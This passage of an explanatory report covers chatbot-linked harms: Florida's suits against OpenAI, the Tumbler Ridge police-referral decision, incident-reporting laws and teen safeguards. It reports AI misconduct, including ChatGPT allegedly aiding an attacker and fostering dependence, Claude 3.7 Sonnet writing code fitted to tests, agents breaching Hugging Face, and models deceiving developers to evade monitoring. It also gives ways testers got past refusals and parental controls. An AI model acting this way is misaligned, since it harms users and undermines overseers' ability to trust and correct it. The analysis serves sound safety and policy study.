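The Florida cases are more serious and more disputed. On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University. A year later the state opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, after prosecutors read the accused student's conversations with ChatGPT. Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports that Attorney General James Uthmeier alleged ChatGPT gave the suspect, Phoenix Ikner, specific advice on weapons, timing and location.

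On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that ChatGPT told Ikner when the student union was busiest, how many deaths would bring national attention and, minutes before the attack, how to operate his handgun. The state takes many of these details from a lawsuit by a victim's widow, so they do not independently confirm her account. OpenAI says ChatGPT provided only factual information and is not responsible for the shooting, according to Ars Technica's *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders* (2026).

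The complaint also covers the killing of two University of South Florida graduate students in 2026. Florida says that the killer plotted their deaths with ChatGPT, though its examples are questions about hiding the crime, such as how to dispose of bodies. In another case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly told him that he was not crazy to suspect her of poisoning him. The allegation is that ChatGPT encouraged a delusion, as in many of the suicide lawsuits, and not that it helped him plan the killing.

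Florida's list includes the Las Vegas explosion and the shooting on 10 February 2026 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The state says Jesse Van Rootselaar killed nine people there, but DW reports eight victims: the 18-year-old shooter's mother and stepbrother at home, then five children and a teacher at a local school. The state may have counted Van Rootselaar, who also died.

The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and to keep minors off ChatGPT.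 The state argued that OpenAI had itself publicly called for such restraints, according to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026). No news of a ruling had appeared by early December.

### When to alert the police

OpenAI's automated system flagged Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, long before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Human reviewers then considered separately whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not refer it to the police. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the company had not seen "credible and imminent planning", which its rule for police referrals then required.

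*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had considered a referral, and that the police confirmed the company contacted them only after the shooting.

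The reviewers may well have applied the rule correctly, since the attack came eight months later and was probably not imminent in June. The fault was in requiring imminence, which excludes someone who is dangerous but has not yet settled on a plan. Banning the account did not reduce the danger outside ChatGPT or keep Van Rootselaar off the service. OpenAI discovered a second account only after the shooter's name became public.

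O'Leary's letter says that OpenAI had loosened the rule "several months ago", with advice from experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. A referral no longer requires the user to have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the June account under the new criteria. This suggests that OpenAI had better criteria before the shooting but had not used them to review accounts it had already banned. The letter does not promise such a review.

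OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on how sensitive its automated systems are. Altman apologised, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". By April 2026, OpenAI notified police when conversations indicated an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). So it still requires imminence but is now more flexible about what counts as evidence of it.

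Police can also ask OpenAI for information. OpenAI's policy (2025) allows it to give governments user data in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. But police have no reason to ask about a user they have never heard of, so a case like Tumbler Ridge depends on the company contacting them first.

Uthmeier wants companies to report much sooner. WFSU (2026) reports that he asked how OpenAI could see someone planning a murder over hours, days or weeks and not alert the authorities. OpenAI told a federal court that it could not have known what the Florida State gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

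The main argument against earlier reporting is that it would expose many innocent people to the police. Suppose that 90 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users will attack someone in the next year. The table compares two invented rules. The strict rule finds half of the attackers and wrongly reports one in a million other users. The loose rule finds 90% of the attackers and wrongly reports one in 10,000 other users.

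| | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers reported | 45 | 81 |
| Harmless users reported | 900 | 90,000 |
| Harmless users reported for each attacker | 20 | 1,111 |

The loose rule would find 36 more attackers, but it would also report 89,100 more harmless people to the police, or 2,475 for each additional attacker. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous for someone in distress. OpenAI told the Globe and Mail that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to young people if officers arrived unannounced. People who fear being reported may also stop confiding violent thoughts, so the company would lose warnings it now receives.

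Those numbers describe a rule applied to every user, but an automated filter had already flagged the Tumbler Ridge account and a person had reviewed it. False alarms would be much less common among accounts that trained staff consider serious enough to ban for violence. Deciding whether to report more of these accounts would require knowing how many there are and how often their owners go on to hurt someone. Neither OpenAI's letter nor its April post gives a figure, although OpenAI promises in the letter to be transparent about referrals.

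Earlier reporting would have given police eight months to act, but nobody can know whether they would have prevented the shooting. Still, one unnecessary police visit does far less harm than eight deaths, so some false alarms are worth accepting. A company could reduce the harm from false alarms by giving a specialist police unit only the information it needs, so that an officer can check for other warning signs before police visit anyone.

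### How much an assistant adds to a search engine

OpenAI has used much the same defence in Las Vegas and Florida, that ChatGPT gave people facts they could have found elsewhere. The frameworks' uplift test also depends on a comparison with existing tools. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI, seeking to dismiss three suits over the Florida State shooting, argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information. The widow of one victim replies that free speech does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

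The defence is strong for single facts but weaker for a whole conversation. Anyone can look up a state's law on fireworks, and a search engine would also have answered some of Livelsberger's other questions. But someone using a search engine has to find the right pages, compare them and apply them to their own case, while an assistant can do that work and suggest what to ask next. Florida alleges that a former football player accused of killing his girlfriend asked ChatGPT whether a fall could explain her wounds, and that it offered to help him check whether the details fitted.

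An assistant also receives more context than most searches reveal. If a user discusses grievances, famous attacks and the busiest time at a particular building, these topics are more alarming together than separately. The developer therefore has a better chance of noticing the danger, whether or not the answers helped the attacker.

To test whether an assistant helps more than a search engine, researchers could give volunteers one or the other, ask them the harmless-looking factual questions from such transcripts, and compare how quickly and accurately they found the answers. This would measure practical help, but not whether a friendly, responsive assistant made an attack feel more reasonable or achievable.

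For now, the evidence of uplift is stronger for fraud than for violence. AI assistants did the North Korean operatives' daily programming well enough to keep their employers satisfied, which a search engine could not have done.

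## How the harms were noticed and what must be reported

OpenAI's filter flagged the Tumbler Ridge account months before the shooting, but such early detection was unusual. Users, relatives and reporters revealed other harms, sometimes years after they began. Legal definitions determine which harms a company must report to a government, and most of these definitions leave out the harms described so far.

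### Who noticed first

The table takes one case from each kind of harm.

| Case | Who brought it to light | When | What the developer's own checks had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sycophantic GPT-4o update | OpenAI's staff, partly from user feedback | Three days after the rollout began | Good test scores and satisfied users, though some testers were uneasy |
| Alice Carrier's conversations about suicide | Her mother and lawyers, in a lawsuit | One and a half to two and a half years after she first raised the subject | The complaint alleges that no conversation reached a human reviewer |
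| The strength of users' attachment to GPT-4o | Customers who protested when OpenAI withdrew it | 451 days after it became ChatGPT's default | An earlier study had found emotional use concentrated in a small group |
| Grok's replies about South Africa | Users of X | Within hours of the prompt change | xAI promised constant monitoring only afterwards |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code written to fit the tests | Anthropic | By the day of release | The model sometimes did this after failing at a general solution |
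| The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account | OpenAI | Eight months before the attack | A filter had flagged the account and reviewers had banned it |

The date for Alice Carrier is when the lawsuit was filed, which is the first public record, so her family may have known much earlier. Reporters exposed Meta's rules on children, and they are absent from the table only because it has one case per kind of harm.

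Developers were the first to notice the harm in three of the six cases. The two quickest discoveries after release involved behaviour that many people saw at once, while the slowest involved private conversations, where each user saw only their own. One would expect this pattern, but six hand-picked cases can't establish it as a rule.

Companies that noticed a problem early did not always fix it or alert the authorities. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the behavior it had disclosed, and OpenAI did not refer the Tumbler Ridge account to the police.

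The table leaves out harms that nobody has noticed, which makes the typical delay look shorter than it is. If half of all harms took a month to surface and half took five years, a table made after one year would contain only the first half. A reader would conclude that a month was typical.

### Why usage data can mislead

The measures in a trial like OpenAI's A/B test show whether people like a product and come back to it. Several of the harms in this report would push them up:

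- Replies that endorsed users' behaviour earned higher ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.
- A companion app that makes it awkward to say goodbye gets longer sessions.
- A user whose coding agent has special-cased the tests sees every test pass and closes the session satisfied.
- The North Korean operatives would have looked like diligent customers.

In these cases the harm itself produces the healthy figure, so a team watching for a fall in satisfaction would see nothing wrong.

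The worst outcomes leave hardly any trace in the data. When a user dies or is hospitalized, their account becomes inactive, just as it would if they had lost interest. Users who decide that a chatbot misled them may leave without clicking thumbs-down, and those who remain are more satisfied.

Small trials also miss rare harms. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 10,000, and a developer tests it on 10,000 people before release. The expected number of victims is one, and there is a 37% chance of none. If one victim sends five times as many messages as before, average use rises by 0.04%, which is too small to notice and is a change the company wants. If released to the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week in April 2025, the update would harm 50,000 of them.

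OpenAI wrote after the sycophancy episode that real-world use helps it spot subtle problems that its tests miss. This is true of problems users recognise. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, collected 4,438 Reddit posts and 48,797 comments about seven chatbots, written between ChatGPT's launch and June 2025, and had a language model sort the complaints. The model's category matched the researchers' own label for 87% of a sample of 200 entries. The most common complaints concerned validity and reliability, such as wrong answers, which users can often see. Safety and fairness came up more in discussions of OpenAI's models than in those of other chatbots.

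Li and colleagues conclude that users report different risks from those that laboratory studies focus on, which is a good reason for developers to read what users write. But they sorted complaints into seven qualities taken from a US government framework, such as "safe" and "privacy-enhanced", and emotional dependence is not one of them. They also collected top-ranking posts, which favours complaints that other users share, and complaints miss flattery that users are content with.

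### What American state laws count

Once a developer learns of a problem, it has to decide whether the law requires a report. OpenAI's internal incident plan covers many kinds of safety incident. The plan lists ways the company may learn of one, including automated monitoring, staff, user feedback, regulators and the press. Staff investigate and then check whether the incident meets the narrower legal criteria for reporting it to an authority.

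California set those criteria in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and relies on two definitions.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

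- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The law excludes risks from information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model of this kind. OpenAI has made a similar argument in the lawsuits over violence.

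A *critical safety incident* is an event that a developer must report, and there are four kinds:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

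Developers have 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York and Illinois copied both definitions almost word for word but shortened the deadline. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours from the time they determine, or have good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) that went forward before enactment also set a 72-hour limit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the final act closely tracks the other two states'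 definitions.

Only the fourth kind of incident can be reportable when nobody has been harmed. Legislators amended the bill to limit some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

The first large test of SB 53, California's AI safety law, came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state found the cyberattack fell below the reporting threshold because there were no reports of the deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses that the first three categories require. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, thinks the governor should have signed his broader 2024 bill instead of vetoing it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI had opposed SB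 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach.

### What the EU code counts

The European Union's reporting rules start from harm to individuals. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a code of practice gives them a recognised way to comply. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that developers must report even if they choose not to follow the code, which is voluntary.

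The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets a deadline for a first report according to the harm:

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Days to report after learning of the model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 |
| Death of a person | 10 |
| Serious harm to a person's health, to fundamental rights, to property or to the environment | 15 |

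Harm to mental health counts because the code covers "mental and/or physical" health, and harm to one person is enough. A developer must report when it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model caused the harm, so it can't wait for proof. It must later supply an analysis of the outputs that led to the incident, along with any related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses.

DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined, and that companies have criticised the confusion. Both "serious" and "indirectly" would be open to argument for a mental illness that develops over months of conversation.

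### A suicide and a flattering update under each definition

Neither of the two cases below was reportable when it happened, because the laws came later. The comparison shows how each definition would apply to the same events now.

| Definition | A suicide like Alice Carrier's | The April 2025 sycophancy update |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (California, New York, Illinois) | No. One death, and none of the three listed kinds of conduct | No. No single incident of that size, and none of the listed conduct |
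| Critical safety incident (the same three states) | Almost certainly not | No. The model flattered its users and did not deceive its developer |
| Serious incident (EU code) | Yes, if the developer finds or reasonably suspects that the model contributed | Only if the developer links it to serious harm to somebody |

Under the state laws, the only doubt is whether the harms count as loss of control, for which a single death is enough to require a report. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes loss of control as the inability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A lawyer could argue that a company is not reliably directing its model if the safeguards fade in long conversations. But OpenAI could have changed or switched off GPT-4o at any time, and the rest of the law concerns models that escape human control, so a regulator would probably reject the argument.

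The state laws require more than 50 deaths or serious injuries from a single incident, and the harms alleged in more than 20 lawsuits, or even 100 suicides, would most naturally count as separate incidents. Mental illness without physical injury falls outside the categories that refer to bodily injury.

Under the EU code, whether a developer must report an incident depends on what it suspects. A company that denies its product caused a death, as OpenAI does in *Raine*, might conclude that it has nothing to report. The European Commission has tried to make reporting easier by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. Developers could also report too much. About 1,700 ChatGPT users are likely to die by suicide each week whether or not they use the product. If a tenth of them lived in the EU, a share invented for illustration, that would be 170 deaths a week. A developer that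 reported every one preceded by a worrying conversation would tell regulators little about which deaths its product had influenced. The code allows companies to combine similar incidents in one report, which would reduce the paperwork but not help establish cause.

The sycophancy update shows a further weakness in the deadline, which starts when a company becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI knew within days how the update behaved, but for the deadline to start, it would also have needed to connect that behavior to serious harm to a particular person. A company that never looks for such connections may never face a deadline. The code partly addresses this by requiring developers to review police and media reports, social media, research and incident databases, and to tell users how to report incidents.

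The rules came too late for GPT-4o. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could begin enforcement only in August 2026, and models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. GPT-4o was retired from ChatGPT long before that deadline.

The high reporting threshold in the state laws has a rationale. An emergency office that received a report for every troubling conversation would struggle to find the one about a weapon, and separate laws on companion chatbots and children cover some of the remaining harms. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy, and calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. But under its current definitions, the law will generate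 almost no evidence about suicides, delusions or dependence.

### What the public can see

Members of the public can also report a critical safety incident in all three states. The authorities must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. All three states exempt developers' reports from public records laws. Officials will publish anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A bereaved parent could not use these summaries to find out whether a company had reported a particular case.

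Outsiders mostly rely on public incident databases for information about individual cases. The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, accepts submissions from anyone, usually with a link to a news story. Editors review them and group reports of the same event under one numbered entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles about AI incidents. The entries typically include a short description, a date, the companies involved and the articles, but seldom the full conversation.

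Because both databases depend heavily on the press, a chatbot harm is usually recorded only if someone connects it with the chatbot and tells a reporter or a court, and an editor finds it newsworthy. Cases involving deaths, children or famous products are therefore much more likely to be included than that of a man who has gradually stopped seeing his friends. Entries also increase when reporters become more interested, so a rise after the Raine family sued in August 2025 would be expected even if assistants had become no more harmful.

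Such records could miss many cases. OpenAI estimated that 1.2 million ChatGPT users a week showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If ChatGPT made matters worse for one in 10,000 of them, a rate invented for illustration, that would be 120 people in a single week. After more than a year, there were just over 20 lawsuits over such conversations.

Collections of users' own posts have a different bias. Many of the complaints about coding agents in Reward Hacking in the Wild describe damage too minor for a newspaper to report, so they show common failures that a press-based database misses. Neither kind of collection can show how often failures happen.

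An official system could reduce these biases by requiring reports whether or not a case reached the news. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examines how the United States might build one, using lessons from nine safety-critical industries, and covers harms to people's safety and rights. The EU code partly does this by requiring companies to report even a single death. But when a company's own monitoring finds nothing, the code directs it to media reports and incident databases, so its official reports would have the same biases as press coverage.

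## Safeguards added to products after the harm

Most of the safeguards that developers added to their assistants from August 2025 onwards followed a lawsuit, a hearing or a news report. No reporting rule prompted any of them.

| Date | Safeguard | What had happened before it |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | ChatGPT suggests breaks in long sessions | The sycophantic update of April |
| September 2025 | ChatGPT passes sensitive conversations to other models; parental controls | The Raine family's lawsuit in August; parents' testimony to Congress |
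| October 2025 | OpenAI retrains GPT-5 on conversations about distress | The same events |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | Megan Garcia's lawsuit of October 2024 and others after it |
| January 2026 | OpenAI starts predicting users' ages; Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters | The hearing in Congress; the Reuters report on Meta's rules |
| May 2026 | ChatGPT can alert a contact whom an adult has chosen | A court's decision in February to group the lawsuits against OpenAI |
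| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens | Florida's lawsuit in June |

Olson (2025), a Bloomberg columnist, called this pattern the technology industry's "crisis playbook". Hours before the hearing in September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would estimate users' ages. O'Brien (2025), in *ChatGPT went from homework helper to confidant to ‘suicide coach’*, reported the parents' testimony at the hearing. OpenAI began predicting ages four months later. The order of events doesn't prove that a lawsuit caused any particular change, since developers may have started some of the work earlier.

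### Retraining, routing and break reminders

In the October 2025 update, OpenAI retrained the model with the same guides to sensitive conversations that it used to estimate how many users were in crisis. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing ideal answers, rating the models' answers or advising on the approach. Retraining affects every reply, so it doesn't depend on a filter recognising a crisis or a user turning on a setting. However, it may not improve replies about problems the guides don't cover. Common Sense Media (2025), a non-profit that rates media for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI that November. It found that they handled explicit talk of suicide better than before but consistently missed other mental health conditions that affect young people.

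OpenAI also estimated how much the rate of inadequate answers fell in real use. The table shows those estimates alongside the clinicians' ratings and the test scores, converted to rates of inadequate answers.

| Area | Inadequate in tests, August version | Inadequate in tests, October version | Estimated fall in real use | Fall found by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% | 9% | 65% | 52% |
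| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 73% | 8% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | About 80% | 42% |

For severe symptoms, undesirable answers fell by 89% in the tests, by an estimated 65% in real use, and by 39% in the clinicians' ratings. The columns are not strictly comparable, because they cover different conversations and the clinicians compared the update with an older model. But only the clinicians' column comes from people judging the answers, and it implies that the new model still gave about half to three-fifths as many undesirable answers as GPT-4o. The estimate for real use covers only the conversations that OpenAI's detector finds, and a model is probably worst at answering the veiled remarks that a detector misses.

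OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI said that these models apply its safety rules more consistently. Routing depends on a program detecting distress, so it can fail in the same slow-building conversations where other filters fail. It also overrides the user's choice of model, which angered people who were attached to GPT-4o.

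Break reminders depend on the length of a session, whatever the user is talking about. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), a test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute, recorded two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts, each in a conversation of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent close to 400 prompts across several chats over three hours saw none. A teenager who starts a new chat for each subject could therefore spend a whole evening on ChatGPT without a reminder.

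### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT's new parental controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed the controls with Common Sense Media. Once a teenager accepts a parent's invitation, the parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off memory, voice and image generation, but cannot read the conversations. If a program detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, a small team of trained staff reviews the case. If the reviewers see acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone notification.

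OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) acknowledges that a determined person can get around the safeguards and that some alerts will be false alarms, which the company prefers to sending no alert. The controls do nothing for a teenager whose parents never set them up. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, and that OpenAI notifies the parent if the teenager does so.

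Adults got a similar option in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how it works:

- The user names one adult, who has a week to accept.
- When a program detects serious talk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start that conversation.
- Trained staff review the case, aiming to finish within an hour.
- If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message that self-harm came up, with no transcript.

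An alert the user consented to is easier to defend than one nobody agreed to. But requiring consent limits the feature to people who planned ahead and had somebody to name, and many of the people described in the lawsuits had withdrawn from others. The warning gives users a chance to reach out first, but they also learn from it which subjects to avoid.

The need for human review limits how many people such alerts can cover. OpenAI estimates that about 1.2 million users a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Reviewing each case for five minutes would take 100,000 hours a week, or 2,500 full-time staff. If only 1% of those users had an alert set up, 25 people could do the work. Wider use would require many more reviewers or a stricter filter that sends them fewer cases.

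Independent testers have mostly found the parental alerts sparse. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (Ersoz, Afroogh and colleagues, 2026) tested them by sending prompts about seven kinds of harm from a child's account linked to a parent's inbox. Physical harm triggered the most alerts, and pornography and health questions triggered some. Fraud, hate speech, malware and privacy violations triggered none. OpenAI had promised alerts only for possible self-harm, so the missing alerts were not a malfunction, though a parent might not know that. An AI model wrote the original prompts, and real children may phrase things differently.

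The Institute's testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and posed as four fictional teenagers in crisis. They talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour, but no parent received an alert. OpenAI told Fried (2026, *Not safe for kids*) that much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. The Institute then found that some accounts had been linked for more than three hours and others for less. It did not say how many of each there were, so the strength of the evidence that alerts failed is uncertain.

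The Institute used some accounts for weeks. On one, before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, testers sent 541 prompts that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to need a crisis resource. The parent received two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. A linking delay of a few hours cannot explain the timing of the second. On another account, after the launch, 251 such prompts also produced two alerts, but both arrived within an hour of the testing on that subject.

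The Institute concludes from this that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, but four alerts are too few to establish that. Testers could test this by linking new accounts a day in advance, then sending the same messages from those accounts and from accounts with a long history of ordinary homework questions.

### Estimating who is a minor

Most of these protections work only if the company knows the user's age. ChatGPT asks for an age at sign-up, but many children give a false one, so since January 2026 a model has estimated whether each account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals as the age of the account, the times of day it is active, patterns of use and the age the user stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics of conversation. An adult mistaken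 for a minor can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or an identity document. Persona deletes these within seven days.

Neither page gives the system's error rates, so any estimate of the problem's size rests on assumptions. If the product has a billion users, 100 million of them minors, and half of the minors give their true age at sign-up, the system has to find the other 50 million among 950 million accounts registered as adult. OpenAI can set the system to catch more minors and misjudge more adults, or to do the reverse.

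| Setting | Undeclared minors it misses | Adults it misjudges | Minors left in the adult version | Adults put in the teen version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 5% | 5 million | 45 million |
| Lenient | 40% | 1% | 20 million | 9 million |

Under the cautious setting, half of the 90 million people the system moves are adults, even though it judges 95% of adults correctly. Switching from the lenient to the cautious setting protects 15 million more minors and restricts 36 million more adults, or 2.4 adults for each extra minor. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake harms each group. An adult can undo the mistake with a selfie, but no one may ever notice a child the system misses.

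OpenAI says that it chooses the safer version when it is unsure of a user's age. It shows no advertisements in the teen version, so it loses revenue when it mistakes an adult for a teenager. That gives it a commercial reason to be lenient, although lawsuits discourage this.

The Institute's testers tried to trigger the system from accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, puberty and locker combinations, and said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but OpenAI never moved the accounts to the teen version. OpenAI told Fried that a prediction can take up to two weeks and that it deliberately relies on several signals. It said users get some extra protection in the meantime, though less than in the teen version.

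A week-long test can't show that a system would still fail after two weeks. But the delay leaves a gap, because a teenager could open a new adult account every two weeks. OpenAI has a reason not to trust a single remark about age, since adults write stories and joke about how old they are. It could still apply the teen protections as soon as a user claims to be 13 and let adults appeal, which would fit its stated preference for the safer version.

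Children under 13 are a separate problem. OpenAI's terms exclude them and its teen version is meant for ages 13 to 17, but two-thirds of the 9- to 17-year-olds in a survey by the Institute had used an AI chatbot. The Washington Post (2025) described a girl who got an iPhone for her eleventh birthday and gradually withdrew from her family and friends before her mother found her chat logs.

### ChatGPT for Teens

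OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the product, launched on 18 August 2026, as a learning tool with stronger default protections. It runs on the same models as the adult version, with different settings, instructions, classifiers and screens. It is supposed to avoid romantic language, refuse sexual and violent role-play, and never imply that it has feelings. OpenAI also added parental alerts for eating disorders, which began on 10 September. According to Ortutay's *Meet OpenAI’s ChatGPT for Teens, which doesn’t talk about sex or suicide* (2026), the company wanted the product to be safe even for teenagers whose parents don't use parental controls.

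The Institute tested ChatGPT on teenagers' accounts in July and early August and repeated the same prompts after the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. The table shows how often ChatGPT's answers to those 201 prompts included each kind of help.

| What the answer did | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
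| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referred the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any of these or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged the user to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77% to 74% amounts to about six prompts and could easily be chance. The fall in hotline referrals is less likely to be chance, and most of it came from a few subjects. The share of answers that named a hotline dropped from 63% to 3% for depression and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm, but rose from 4% to 58% for drug use. Before the launch, nearly all of ChatGPT's answers contained a question, such as whether the user felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. The answers also became about half as long, while their reading level rose from eighth grade to roughly tenth.

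OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the Institute can't attribute the differences to the teen version alone. It also did not measure agreement among its scorers. OpenAI told Fried that its own, larger data showed that ChatGPT displayed more hotline information to under-18s over the same period, but the article gives no figures. The Institute receives money from AI companies, and ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media's funders include OpenAI, which makes it less likely that the group set out to attack the company.

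Refusals have improved more clearly than referrals. In a test reported by Education Week (2025), before any of these controls existed, researchers posing as teenagers got around ChatGPT's refusals by saying the information was for a presentation. It advised one of them on how to "safely self-harm" within two minutes. A year later, the Institute found that ChatGPT generally did not supply self-harm methods or extreme diet plans and consistently refused sexual role-play. The change is large, although different people ran the two tests.

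Other rules worked less well. ChatGPT refused to act out a scene in which someone threatened herself with a gun, but began narrating it in the next sentence. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it acknowledged the concern but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." After another tester described signs of psychosis and then claimed to be joking, ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory. In a conversation about hearing voices, ChatGPT displayed a message asking the user to pick the better of two versions of an answer. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic update had relied partly on such choices, which a person in a psychotic episode is poorly placed to make.

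Teenagers can also get round the parental settings with little effort:

- During study hours set by a parent, ChatGPT adds "@study" to each message so that it tutors instead of answering. Deleting the prefix once per chat switches this off, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment that testers gave it.
- Changing the time zone on a phone or computer defeats the hours when ChatGPT is supposed to be unavailable.
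- Opening a second account, or using ChatGPT without logging in, avoids the link to a parent altogether.

OpenAI told Fried that it intended study hours to be flexible. That is reasonable for homework, but the hours when ChatGPT is unavailable are meant to block access, and the company could enforce them using its own clock.

### Character.AI and Meta

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat with its characters for under-18s by 25 November. In the meantime, it limited them to two hours of chat a day and lowered the limit in stages. Teenagers could still use the characters to make videos and stories. The company said it would identify minors with its own age model and outside verification services.

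A complete ban for minors avoids the hardest technical problem, because no filter has to judge which conversations are becoming dangerous. But it works only if the company can tell which users are minors. A minor whom Character.AI mistakes for an adult gets the product that the company has decided is unsuitable for children, while one whom ChatGPT mistakes for an adult still gets the ordinary adult safeguards.

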